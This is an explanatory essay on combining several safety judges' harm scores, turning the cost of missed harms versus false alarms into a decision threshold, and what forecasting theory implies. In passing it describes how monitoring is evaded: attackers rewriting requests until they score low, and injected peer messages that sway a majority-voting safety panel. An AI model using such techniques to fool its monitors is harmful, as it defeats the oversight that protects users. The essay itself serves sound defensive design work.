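# How to combine multiple safety judgments when missed harms cost more than false alarms

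## What is combined, and the rules for combining it

Companies that offer AI systems to the public usually screen the traffic. One program checks the user's message, and another may check the model's reply. If either finds something dangerous, the system blocks the message, hands it to a less capable model or sends it to a person for review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, reports that developers increasingly deploy such filters in layers around a safety-trained model, and that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

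Any one check makes mistakes, so designers often run several on the same message and combine the results. The rule for combining them matters when the checks disagree. Letting a harmful message through is usually far worse than stopping a harmless one, so a rule that estimates the typical judgment well may still lead to bad decisions.

### Judges and harm scores

A safety classifier is a model trained to recognise harmful content. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes a user's request, with or without the assistant's reply, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in its policy, such as chemical weapons or illegal activities. By default, it flags the input if any score is at least 0.5.

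The alternative is to give a general-purpose language model the policy in its prompt and ask whether the content breaks it. The model answers in words, but you can usually calculate a score as well, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next. Hu's *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of content moderators on seven benchmarks, gives the model two options, A for "flag" and B for "do not flag", and divides the probability of A by the sum of both probabilities. If A has probability 0.30 and B has 0.10, the score is 0.75. Some commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and for those Hu has only the confidence, from 1 to 10, that the model states when asked.

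The probability is worth having because a yes or no doesn't distinguish 0.51 from 0.99. *Send Probabilities, Not Answers* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that watch a room through several cameras, points out that a yes or no is the same probability with a cutoff applied at one half.

From here on, "judge" means either kind of model, and "panel" means the set of judgments that a system combines for one item. All scores are harm scores from 0 to 1, where higher means more likely harmful. Some published systems use safety scores instead, where higher means more likely safe. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) uses safety scores, and in one of its examples the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" got 0.98, while the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" got 0.41. Subtracting these from 1 gives harm scores of 0.02 and 0.59. This reverses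 the order, so the lowest safety score becomes the highest harm score, and taking the 25th percentile of safety scores is equivalent to taking the 75th percentile of harm scores.

### Why one item has several scores

Those two refusals mean the same thing, yet their scores fall on opposite sides of 0.5. A designer concerned about this can paraphrase an item several times and have a single judge score every version, which produces a panel of scores to combine.

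More commonly, the panel consists of different judges, and how much they disagree depends heavily on the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six language models to label queries as safe, dual-use or unsafe. On 300 English queries about advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, Llama-3.3-70B labelled 81% safe, while Gemma-3-27B labelled 13% safe and most of the rest dual-use. The models were much closer on queries about violence, crime and similar subjects, where none labelled more than about 7% safe.

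A designer can also have the same judge assess the same text repeatedly. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 prompts ten times, with its randomness setting at zero. Its verdict was the same all ten times on 40 prompts and varied on the other ten. The task was picking the better answer, which may well produce more close calls than spotting harm. Hu tested smaller open models on safety items and found that error rates barely changed across three random seeds. Repeated samples can therefore add useful information with one judge and almost none with another.

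Sometimes the several scores come from inside one classifier. Ovalle and colleagues take the highest of their classifier's 14 category scores when they need a single number for an item. To train the same classifier, they built a larger "teacher" model, trained it three times from different random starting points, and averaged the three results. Averaging makes sense here because the three runs estimate the same quantity, so it reduces the random error in each. The 14 categories measure different quantities, and a message about nerve agents is no safer for scoring near zero on fraud, so it makes sense to take the highest score. Panels of judges are difficult largely because they fall somewhere between these cases. The judges answer the same question, but one of them may catch something the others miss.

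### Missed harms and false alarms

Hu measures a judge's missed harms (the share of harmful items it passes) separately from its false alarms (the share of harmless items it flags). Llama-3.1-8B missed 8% of the harmful items and flagged 85% of the harmless ones, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% and flagged 10%. OLMo has the higher overall accuracy, 68% against Llama's 54%, but that would be little reassurance to an operator whose main concern is missed harms.

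A missed harm can be far worse than a false alarm. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false alarms and knew they would frustrate legitimate users, but misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. A false alarm gave a student a weaker answer about cell division, whereas a missed harm might have helped someone build a biological weapon.

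In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier, retrained it, and reported that about 85% fewer biology queries went to the weaker model in its tests. It also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. The improvement came from a better classifier. Changing the combining rule or the threshold can achieve less, because for a given set of scores, a lower threshold reduces missed harms but increases false alarms.

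### Seven scores and the rules applied to them

Suppose that seven judges score one message and return these harm scores:

0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90.

Six of the seven numbers are low and one is very high. A combining rule turns them into one score or verdict. If it gives a score, the system flags the message when that score reaches the decision threshold, a cutoff derived from the costs of missed harms and false alarms.

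| Rule | What it does | Result for the seven scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds the scores and divides by their number | 0.229 |
| Median | Sorts the scores and takes the middle one | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops equally many scores from each end and averages the rest | 0.13, after dropping one from each end |
| Quantile | Finds the value below which a given share of the scores lies | 0.19 for the 0.8 quantile, 0.48 for the 0.9 quantile |
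| Maximum | Takes the highest score | 0.90 |
| Quorum | Counts the judges that vote "harmful" and flags the item if at least *k* of them do | One vote, if a vote needs a score of 0.5; a flag only when *k* = 1 |

The mean is nearly twice the median because of one judge. If that judge had returned 0.21, the mean would have been 0.13 and the median would still have been 0.12. NIST, the US standards agency, has a more extreme example in its statistics handbook. It drew 10,000 random numbers from a symmetric distribution with very heavy tails, centred on zero. Their median was -0.016, but a few enormous values raised the mean to 3.70. The median stayed near zero because it depends on the ranks of the values, so how far out the extreme ones lie doesn't affect it.

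That stability is less clearly an advantage here than in most of statistics, because the extreme value may be the only correct one.

The quantiles in the table depend on how the software interpolates, because the 0.8 quantile of seven scores falls between two of them. The default in the statistics language R and in Excel finds the position 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8, which is four fifths of the way from the fifth score (0.15) to the sixth (0.20), and gives 0.19. The table follows that convention. NIST's *PERCENTILE*, the manual page for the agency's own software, uses 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 by default, which falls between the sixth score (0.20) and the seventh (0.90) and gives 0.48. The manual describes the common methods as fairly similar but warns about small samples, and that warning applies to a panel of seven with one outlier. With a decision threshold of 0.3, the NIST default would flag the message and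 the R and Excel default would let it through, even though both apply nominally the same rule to the same scores.

A quorum of *k* out of *n* judges can range from a single vote (*k* = 1) to unanimity (*k* = *n*), with a simple majority in between (*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, 2026). Low quorums can also be useful outside safety. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check programming feedback and found them much too ready to approve it. Letting any four of the 14 reject an item caught 31% of the bad feedback, compared with 19% for a majority vote. Even 31% is low, because most of the judges missed the same kind of problem.

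For a panel of three, the median works like a majority vote, which is why *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, uses it. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a score that none of them gave.

Whether a message is flagged depends on the threshold as well as the rule. At 0.5, the default in Iris Content Guard, only the maximum or a quorum of one would flag the example message. At 0.2, the mean of 0.229 would also flag it, but the median would still be well below the threshold.

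### Is the lone 0.90 a mistake?

The practical question is whether the judge behind the 0.90 made an error or was the only one that saw the harm.

Outside safety, the minority view is more often wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examines 686 cases in which several language models debated a question and ended up split. Always siding with the minority would have corrected 175 wrong answers and spoiled 511 right ones, a ratio of about one to three. That would have sharply reduced accuracy, but it would still have been the better policy if each correction had mattered more than three times as much as each new error. Split votes on harmful content may not follow the same ratio, but the same calculation would apply.

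The camera study by Chang and colleagues shows that a minority of yes votes can be right or wrong. In one scene, only one of four cameras could see an apple. The model for that camera correctly gave a probability above 0.999 that an apple was present, while the other three gave almost zero. In another room, which had no vase, five of 32 models mistook a potted plant for a vase. Accepting any single yes worked less well as cameras were added, and accuracy on absent objects fell from 79.9% with four cameras to 46.6% with 32. A majority vote suppressed such false alarms but missed objects that only one camera could see.

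The comparison with safety judges is imperfect because a camera can have a view that no other camera has, whereas seven judges usually read the same text. A lone judge can still be right, perhaps because its training covered a slang term or chemical synonym that the others' training lacked. But this is a weaker reason to trust a lone judge than a unique view of the apple is to trust a lone camera.

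Whether to flag the item depends on more than the seven scores. If a missed harm is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, even a modest chance that the 0.90 is right justifies a flag; if the two are equally bad, it probably does not. It also matters which judge produced the score. On Hu's figures, Llama-3.1-8B flags harmful items only about 1.1 times as often as harmless ones, so a flag from it is almost no evidence of harm, while for OLMo-2-7B the ratio is nearly 5. The judge matters for low scores too. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three models grade replies in mental-health, companion and coaching chats. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 9.7% of the replies to users in crisis as failures and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8%, so a pass from Gemini was weaker evidence of safety. Finally, someone may be trying to manipulate the scores. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM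 Safety Panels* (2026) tested six models that voted by majority after all receiving the same message from a supposed peer with the wrong label for the item. The panel then flagged every harmless item in the test, while its misses on harmful items changed little. The models gave way far more readily to pressure towards flagging than to pressure towards passing, so a high score could also result from manipulation, even though most attackers would want a low one.

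## Turning two costs into one decision threshold

A screening system has to flag or allow each message without knowing for certain whether it is harmful. Suppose it estimates the probability of harm as *p*. Let a false alarm cost 1, a missed harm cost *R* (the cost ratio), and a correct decision cost nothing.

Flagging is a mistake only if the message is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × 1. Allowing is a mistake only if the message is harmful, so its expected cost is *p* × *R*. Flagging is at least as cheap when

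1 − *p* ≤ *pR*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ 1/(1 + *R*).

The decision threshold is therefore 1/(1 + *R*). *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. The cost of an error is then how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same item. Suppose every flag costs 1 in reviewer time and a missed harm costs 5. Missing a harmful message then costs only 4 more than catching it, and flagging a harmless one costs 1 more than leaving it alone, so *R* is 4 and the threshold is 0.2.

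The action with the lower expected cost can therefore be probably wrong. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. With *R* = 4, flagging a message that is 75% likely to be harmless has an expected cost of 0.75 and allowing it has an expected cost of 1, so flagging is the better choice.

The table applies the formula to the seven scores from the previous section (0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90), treating each rule's result as *p*.

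| Cost ratio *R* | Threshold | Rules that flag the message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Maximum |
| 4 | 0.2 | Mean, 0.9 quantile, maximum |
| 20 | 0.048 | All |
| 100 | 0.0099 | All |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | All |

From here on, the running example uses *R* = 4 and a threshold of 0.2, where the rules disagree. At *R* = 20, even the lowest of the seven scores is above the threshold, so every rule gives the same result for this message. At such high ratios, the judges need to distinguish a 2% risk from a 0.2% risk, and some can't. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found in *ConformalGuard* that the scores they obtained from commercial language models took only 10 or 11 distinct values.

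### Reading the ratio from an existing threshold

If the scores are real probabilities, the formula also gives the cost ratio implied by a threshold *t*, which is (1 − *t*)/*t*. The common default of 0.5 implies that a missed harm is exactly as bad as a false alarm, and few operators of a safety filter would say they believe that.

Medical researchers use decision thresholds to work out how patients and doctors weigh the two errors. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, consider a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The researchers doubt that many men would require a 50% risk before having a biopsy, since that would mean treating the two errors as equally bad.

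Using a threshold above 0.5 means treating a missed harm as less serious than a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulate security analysts who investigate an alert only when its score is at least 0.7. This treats a missed attack as less than half as bad as a false alarm. But the paper sets the costs at 10 for a missed attack and 1 for a false alarm, which give a threshold of 0.09.

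### Why the ratio is hard to state

Harms differ greatly in severity, so no single number describes the cost of missing every kind. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, sorts harmful content into 11 categories, including hate speech, privacy violations and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The cost of a miss also depends on what the protected model can do. In September 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable there, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless uses.

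The cost of a false alarm depends on what happens after the flag. A refusal leaves the user with no answer, while a switch to a weaker model only lowers the answer's quality. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted to it. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap is only a rough guide to what users lost.

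An average can also hide which users are most affected. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, but a biologist would have encountered them almost constantly. One remedy is to treat users differently. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, while the general public gets the same underlying model with strong safeguards. A vetted laboratory is less likely to be planning harm and loses more from a false alarm, so both *p* and *R* are lower.

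The formula uses the same cost for every false alarm, but the thousandth alert of the day probably has a higher cost than the first, because it takes reviewers' attention away from the others. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe "alert fatigue", in which large volumes of alerts, frequent false alarms and time pressure make analysts less attentive and less consistent. Past some point, lowering the threshold may cause reviewers to miss harmful messages that the system flagged.

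### Ways to settle on a ratio

Some costs have a market price. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) priced human review at the reviewers' hourly rate and an undetected moderation error at the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error. This method may be reasonable for a company protecting its revenue, but it leaves out harm to people who aren't its customers, and there is no comparable market price for the harm from a biological weapon.

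A question about numbers of cases is often easier to answer than one about costs. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. That gives a threshold of 10% and a ratio of 9, because the doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each useful one. An operator could likewise ask how many flagged messages its reviewers should be willing to read to find one harmful message. An answer of five gives the running example's threshold of 0.2.

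Using a separate ratio for each category solves much of the severity problem. With a ratio of 1,000 for weapons and 4 for hate speech, the thresholds are 0.001 and 0.2. But checking each category on its own can still miss messages that should be flagged. Suppose a message has a 0.15 chance of being hate speech and a 0.15 chance of violating privacy, can't be both, and *R* is 4 for each. Neither score reaches 0.2, but the message has a 0.3 chance of being harmful, so it should be flagged. The exact method multiplies each category's probability by its ratio, adds the results, and flags the message if the total is at least the probability that the message is harmless.

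An operator who can't say how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm can instead cap the share of legitimate inputs that trigger an intervention. Bista and colleagues use labelled examples to find a threshold that respects this cap. In their test on emails, of which 2% were malicious, the method removed 25 unnecessary reviews per 10,000 emails with one of the classifiers. A cap suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers, but it still implies a weighting of the two errors. If the cap leads to a threshold of 0.6 on calibrated scores, the operator is treating missed harms as less serious than false alarms, and probably needs more reviewers or a better judge.

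The limit can instead apply to missed harms. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses the "false omission rate", the share of allowed items that are harmful. A limit on this rate can be too loose when harm is rare. If 1% of all traffic is harmful, a system that allows everything meets a limit of 2%.

### Counting caution twice

Suppose *p* is a calibrated probability given all the scores, meaning that among messages with the same seven scores, a share *p* are harmful. The threshold set by the cost ratio then accounts for the whole difference in costs. A designer who also chooses a cautious combining rule, such as taking the maximum score, because missed harms cost more is mistakenly counting that difference twice.

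Suppose past records show that 12% of messages with scores like our seven were harmful. With the operator's chosen *R* of 4, allowing the message has an expected cost of 0.12 × 4 = 0.48, and flagging it has an expected cost of 0.88. A designer who compares the maximum score, 0.90, with the threshold of 0.2 will still flag it, although flagging would be justified only if *R* were at least 7.3.

The maximum could still lead to the right decision for another reason. If the records showed that 40% of such messages were harmful, because a lone dissenting judge had often spotted real harm, then *p* would be 0.40 and a flag would be correct. That value of *p* would come from the evidence and would be the same whatever the two errors cost.

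*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) makes this argument about US cancer regulation. Government agencies used a cautious assumption at each step of estimating a risk, and the exaggerations multiplied. If each of five factors is doubled, the final estimate is 32 times too high. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report the expected risk, and policymakers to express their caution in how much weight they gave to preventing cancer.

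Exaggeration also distorts comparisons, because it is rarely uniform. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if agencies always use results from the most sensitive animal species, the bias grows with the number of species tested. Taking the maximum of several judges' scores has the same problem, since adding a judge can raise the result but never lower it. If reviewers read the highest-scoring messages first, uneven exaggeration puts the wrong ones at the top. In *Has risk assessment become too conservative* (Resources), Adam Finkel of the Center for Risk Management warned against hastily abandoning prudence in response to such criticisms. His warning applies here to some extent, because the case against a cautious rule depends on a good estimate of *p*.

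Double counting appears in recent work on AI systems. Chowdhury and Tanvir add a "safety override" that investigates any alert with a calibrated probability between 0.45 and 0.55, even if it falls below the threshold. Their threshold is 0.09, so the override never changes a decision, because every alert in that range would be investigated anyway.

A less visible case is the cost formula that Bachar and colleagues use to decide when a person should check a model's verdict, which counts each error twice. It adds the full cost of a missed error and also subtracts that cost when a reviewer catches one. With their cost values, review should become worthwhile when the chance of an error reaches 64%, but the formula puts the threshold at 32%. Elkan warns about this kind of mistake and recommends measuring every cost and benefit from the same baseline.

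### Where the threshold is not enough

The argument against extra caution fails if the scores aren't calibrated. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg describe a model whose predictions have all been divided by ten. It still ranks patients correctly, but a man with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and declines a biopsy. Even accurate classifiers can give unreliable confidence estimates. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest safety classifiers it tested, gave less reliable estimates than its own model. Poor estimates can also make the formula too cautious to be useful. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), a fixed cost-based rule sent every support ticket to a human in seven of the set-ups that relied on prompted language models.

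Scores can also be miscalibrated because harmful messages are more or less common in ordinary use than in the calibration data. About half the items in Hu's benchmark are harmful, while in ordinary use the share might be 1%. Elkan shows how to convert a probability from one population to another, assuming that harmful messages look the same in both populations and that harmless messages do too. A score of 0.90 that is correct when half the messages are harmful becomes 0.083 when 1% are, well below our threshold of 0.2.

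Ignoring this can make screening worse than flagging nothing. Hu calculates the cost per message as the false-alarm rate times the share of harmless messages, plus *R* times the miss rate times the share of harmful ones. With 1% of messages harmful and *R* = 10, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest cost of the models compared, at about 0.15 per message, but flagging nothing would cost 0.10. The model's fixed yes-or-no verdicts raise too many false alarms when so few messages are harmful.

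Another difficulty is that harms vary in severity, but *p* measures only how likely harm is. Two messages can both have *p* = 0.05 even though one, if harmful, is probably an insult and the other a recipe for nerve gas. Estimating the expected cost of allowing each message accounts for this difference. When the judges predict severity itself and large underestimates are especially costly, forecasting theory can support using a high quantile or a "linex" rule, which responds to skew.

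Combining the scores is harder when the judges see different evidence. Suppose 5% of messages are harmful, and two judges each give a message a calibrated score of 0.15. If both scores rest on the same suspicious phrase, the probability of harm stays near 0.15. If they rest on unrelated clues, and the scores are independent among harmful messages and among harmless ones, the probability given both is 0.37. The message should then be flagged even though neither score reaches the 0.2 threshold. A combined score above the average of the individual scores, or even above their maximum, may therefore be a correct estimate of *p*.

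Finally, a calibration measurement describes only the traffic it was made on, and attackers change the traffic. Anthropic notes that sophisticated actors make dangerous biology requests look like ordinary research. If only 2% of past messages that scored 0.02 were harmful, that rate is weak evidence about a message that someone rewrote until it scored 0.02. A more cautious combining rule can then be justified if it makes the scores harder to manipulate.

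## What forecasting theory says about unequal costs

Economists have studied unequal error costs since the 1960s, mostly for quantities such as sales or inflation. One of their central results is that when guessing too low is the worse mistake, the best forecast is a high quantile of the outcome's distribution. This usually doesn't justify combining safety judges by taking a high quantile of their scores, because the scores have a different distribution from the outcome.

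Standard forecasting theory assumes that the cost of an error grows with its square, so a guess that is 10 too high is as bad as one that is 10 too low, and the best forecast is the mean. The economist Clive Granger questioned this assumption in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969) because the costs of errors in business are often lopsided. He suggested adding a constant to the usual forecast, a method he called useful but suboptimal. He proved that the constant can be zero when costs are symmetric, under fairly general conditions.

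### A price for each unit of error

Suppose an operator must decide today how many flagged messages its reviewers can read tomorrow. Each message beyond that number goes unread and costs *a* = 4. Each unused review slot costs *b* = 1 in wasted wages. Economists call this "lin-lin" loss because the cost rises linearly with the error, whether the forecast is too low or too high.

Let *F*(*f*) be the probability that the number of messages turns out to be at or below the forecast *f*. Now raise the forecast by one. With probability 1 − *F*(*f*) the extra place gets used and saves *a*, and with probability *F*(*f*) it stands empty and costs *b*. Raising the forecast pays until the two sides balance:

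*a*(1 − *F*(*f*)) = *bF*(*f*), which gives *F*(*f*) = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The best forecast is therefore the *a*/(*a* + *b*) quantile of the outcome. When *a* is four times *b*, that is the 0.8 quantile, and when they are equal, it is the median. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, derive the same formula with calculus and point out that it doesn't require a normal distribution.

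If the number of messages is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, the 0.8 quantile is about 1,084. Planning for 84 messages more than the mean, as a safety margin, cuts the expected cost from 199 to 140, or by about 30%.

### A fixed margin can be worse than none

A margin of 84 is right only when the standard deviation is 100. On a predictable day the standard deviation might be 20, which puts the 0.8 quantile only 17 above the mean, and an operator that still adds 84 pays for many idle reviewers.

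| Standard deviation | Expected cost with no margin | With a fixed margin of 84 | With the best margin for that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 199 | 140 | 140 |
| 20 | 40 | 84 | 28 |

On the predictable day, the fixed margin produces twice the loss of no margin. Christoffersen and Diebold proved that a fixed margin always does worse than none once uncertainty is low enough, which in this example means a standard deviation below about 43. Granger's constant worked because he studied normal processes in which the uncertainty of the forecast never changes.

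### When large shortfalls are disastrous

Under lin-lin loss, the thousandth unread message adds no more loss than the first. Linex loss suits cases where large underestimates are much worse than small ones. If *e* is the outcome minus the forecast, the loss is *b*(exp(*ae*) − *ae* − 1). With a positive *a*, the loss grows roughly exponentially when the forecast is too low and roughly linearly when it is too high. The letters have new meanings here, with *a* setting how steep the exponential side is and *b* scaling the whole loss without affecting the best forecast.

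With *a* = 0.02, the loss from being 100 messages short is about four times the loss from having 100 places too many. For errors of 200, the ratio is 16.

Expected cost is lowest when the average of exp(*ae*) equals 1. For a normal outcome with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², that average is exp(*a*(*μ* − *f*) + *a*²*σ*²/2), which equals 1 when the exponent is zero. The best forecast is therefore

*f* = *μ* + (*a*/2)*σ*².

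The margin now depends on the variance, so it reacts more strongly to changes in uncertainty. It is 100 messages when the standard deviation is 100 and four when the standard deviation is 20. If the outcome *y* is not assumed to be normally distributed, the best forecast is (1/*a*) times the log of the average of exp(*ay*). This forecast also increases when the outcome has a long upper tail, and combining rules that respond to skew are based on the same idea.

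### From quantities to flags

A safety filter usually has to forecast a yes-or-no outcome, which is 1 if a message is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The outcome is 1 with probability *p*. The 0.8 quantile is the lowest value with at least 80% of the probability at or below it. If *p* is 0.12, 88% of the probability is at 0, so the 0.8 quantile is 0, or "harmless". If *p* is 0.40, only 60% is at 0, so the 0.8 quantile is 1, or "harmful".

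The answer changes when *p* passes 0.2, the same threshold that comes from comparing expected costs at a cost ratio of 4. (At exactly 0.2, the two actions have equal expected costs.) For any cost ratio *R*, the quantile is *R*/(1 + *R*) and the answer changes at 1/(1 + *R*). Lin-lin theory therefore gives the ordinary expected-cost threshold, with no further margin to add.

The margin for uncertainty has vanished because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on *p*. Doubt about *p* makes no difference either, because the expected cost of each action is a linear function of *p*. If *p* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, each action has the same expected cost as if *p* were certainly 0.15.

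Adding a fixed margin to every score has the same effect as changing the cost ratio. If the threshold is 0.2, adding 0.1 to every score is equivalent to lowering the threshold to 0.1, which implies a 9:1 cost ratio of missed harms to false alarms.

Taking the 0.8 quantile of the judges' scores is a different calculation. Suppose that the judges return

0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.25,

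and that past records show that 15% of messages with such scores were harmful. That is below the threshold of 0.2, so the system should allow the message. But the 0.8 quantile of the scores is 0.216, and a designer who compares that with 0.2 will flag it. If the judges had all returned 0.15, the same designer would have allowed it. The disagreement among the judges changed the decision without changing the probability of harm.

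Another option is to replace each score with a vote and take the 0.8 quantile of the votes, which means flagging a message when more than 20% of the judges vote "harmful". This would be right if the share of votes equalled the probability of harm, but there's little reason to expect that. If seven well-calibrated judges all give a message a 0.3 chance of being harmful, and each votes "harmful" only at 0.5 or above, none of them will, although at 4 to 1 the message should be flagged.

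Costs can also be built into the probabilities. Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, reweight outcomes by the costs of error, so that a deliberately biased forecast becomes unbiased under the new probabilities. The equivalent for a safety filter is to count every harmful case four times. A probability of *p* then becomes 4*p*/(1 + 3*p*), and the right threshold becomes 0.5. A message with *p* = 0.12 gets a reweighted score of 0.35, which is still below the threshold.

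A developer may have already trained a judge with extra weight on missed harms. If the scores include a weight of 4 and the operator also sets the threshold at 0.2 to reflect a cost ratio of 4, the system will flag anything with a true probability of at least 0.059. The effective cost ratio is then 16, the square of the ratio the operator chose.

### Where a high quantile of the scores makes sense

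The quantile argument becomes more useful when both harm and the response come in degrees. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 10 and the operator picks a response on the same scale, from doing nothing, through giving a warning or switching to a weaker model, to suspending the account. If each level of under-reaction costs 4 and each level of over-reaction costs 1, the best response is the 0.8 quantile of the forecast distribution for the message's true severity.

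The operator doesn't know that distribution, but it has several judges' severity ratings. The 0.8 quantile of those ratings is a reasonable substitute if they are spread roughly as the true severity could be. The operator can check this on past messages for which investigators later established the true severity. It should have been at or below the ratings' 0.8 quantile in about 80% of cases.

If the figure is only 60%, the ratings are too low or too close together, perhaps because the judges share a blind spot, as the 14 models that Jain and colleagues tested on programming feedback often did. If it is 95%, the quantile is too high, possibly because of random disagreement between judges. The check should also hold separately for messages the judges agree on and messages they don't. Otherwise, a correct average could hide too much caution on disputed messages and too little on the rest.

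Even a perfectly estimated 0.8 quantile ignores how bad the worst outcomes are, which is a serious weakness in safety work. If a message has an 85% chance of severity 0 and a 15% chance of severity 8, the 0.8 quantile is 0. It would still be 0 if the 8 were a 10, or 1,000 on a longer scale. Under lin-lin loss this is correct, because a response one level higher would be unnecessary 85% of the time, and the benefit in the other 15% is too small to offset that even when weighted 4 to 1. Few people would accept a response of 0 if severity 8 meant working instructions for a nerve agent.

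Linex loss gives a very different answer. With *a* = 1 on this scale, the best response to the same message is about 6.1, because the small chance of a large shortfall dominates the calculation. With *a* = 0.5 it is about 4.4. The result depends heavily on *a*, which is hard to choose, but for harms with a catastrophic tail this seems better than using a rule that doesn't account for the tail.

The best forecast depends on the cost function, so no single number will suit every user. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, concluded that forecasters generally need to provide the whole predicted distribution, since the mean is the best forecast only in a very limited class of situations. For a yes-or-no harm, a calibrated *p* is the whole distribution, but for graded harm, a panel that reports only an average severity discards information the operator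 needs.

### Do unequal costs change the weights?

So far, the costs have determined what to do with a distribution. They could also affect how much weight each judge should get when the system averages the judges' severity estimates.

Under squared error, the classic solution is to choose the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. For two unbiased forecasts with independent errors and variances of 1 and 2, the best weights are two thirds and one third. These give a combined variance of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for a simple average. Estimating the weights from limited data can easily erase a gain of this size. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, reviewed more than 50 years of research and found that simple averages are hard to beat. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, add that estimation error can explain this only if the ideal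 weights would have improved little on a simple average.

Elliott and Timmermann showed in *Optimal Forecast Combination Under General Loss Functions and Forecast Error Distributions* (2002; journal version 2004) that equal weights, which usually work well, can stop working well when costs are asymmetric and errors are skewed.

When forecasts are unbiased and their errors are jointly normal, unequal costs don't change the best weights for combining the forecasts. Any weighted average of the errors is also normal, so the weights change only its spread. The smallest spread gives the lowest expected cost whichever kind of error costs more. Unequal costs affect only the margin that the forecaster then adds to the combined forecast. The same reasoning applies to elliptically symmetric distributions, a wider family in which every weighted average has the same shape.

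Skewed errors break this argument because the weights then change the shape as well. Suppose that two judges rate severity from 0 to 100, and that their errors are independent:

- Judge A is 1 point too high on nine messages in ten and 9 points too low on the tenth.
- Judge B is 1 point too low on nine messages in ten and 9 points too high on the tenth.

Both are right on average and have the same variance. Each point of underestimation costs 4, and each point of overestimation costs 1. The table gives each option's average cost after adding the constant that minimizes that cost.

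| Forecast used | Mean squared error | Average cost at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A alone | 9.0 | 4.00 |
| Judge B alone | 9.0 | 1.00 |
| Equal average | 4.5 | 2.25 |

The average has half the squared error of either judge, but it incurs more than twice the penalty of Judge B alone. Adding 1 point to Judge B's estimates removes the usual error and leaves only an occasional overestimate. Judge A occasionally makes large underestimates, which carry the heavier penalty. Averaging brings half of each one into the result, so the best weight for Judge A in this example is zero.

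This result requires both ingredients. With equal costs per point, the equal average is again the best choice for these two judges. Chan and Pauwels (2023) prove a broader result for symmetric costs in *Optimal Forecast Combination with Mean Absolute Error Loss*. If the weights must sum to one, minimising the average absolute error gives the same weights as minimising squared error, and under their assumptions this holds for many skewed distributions too. In their opening example, both methods give the first forecast a weight of 0.23. When the weights must sum to one half, the methods give it different weights, 0.16 and 0.11. The errors in that example are almost symmetric, with a skewness of about 0.01, so it is a weak illustration of the skewed case that the theorem is also meant to cover.

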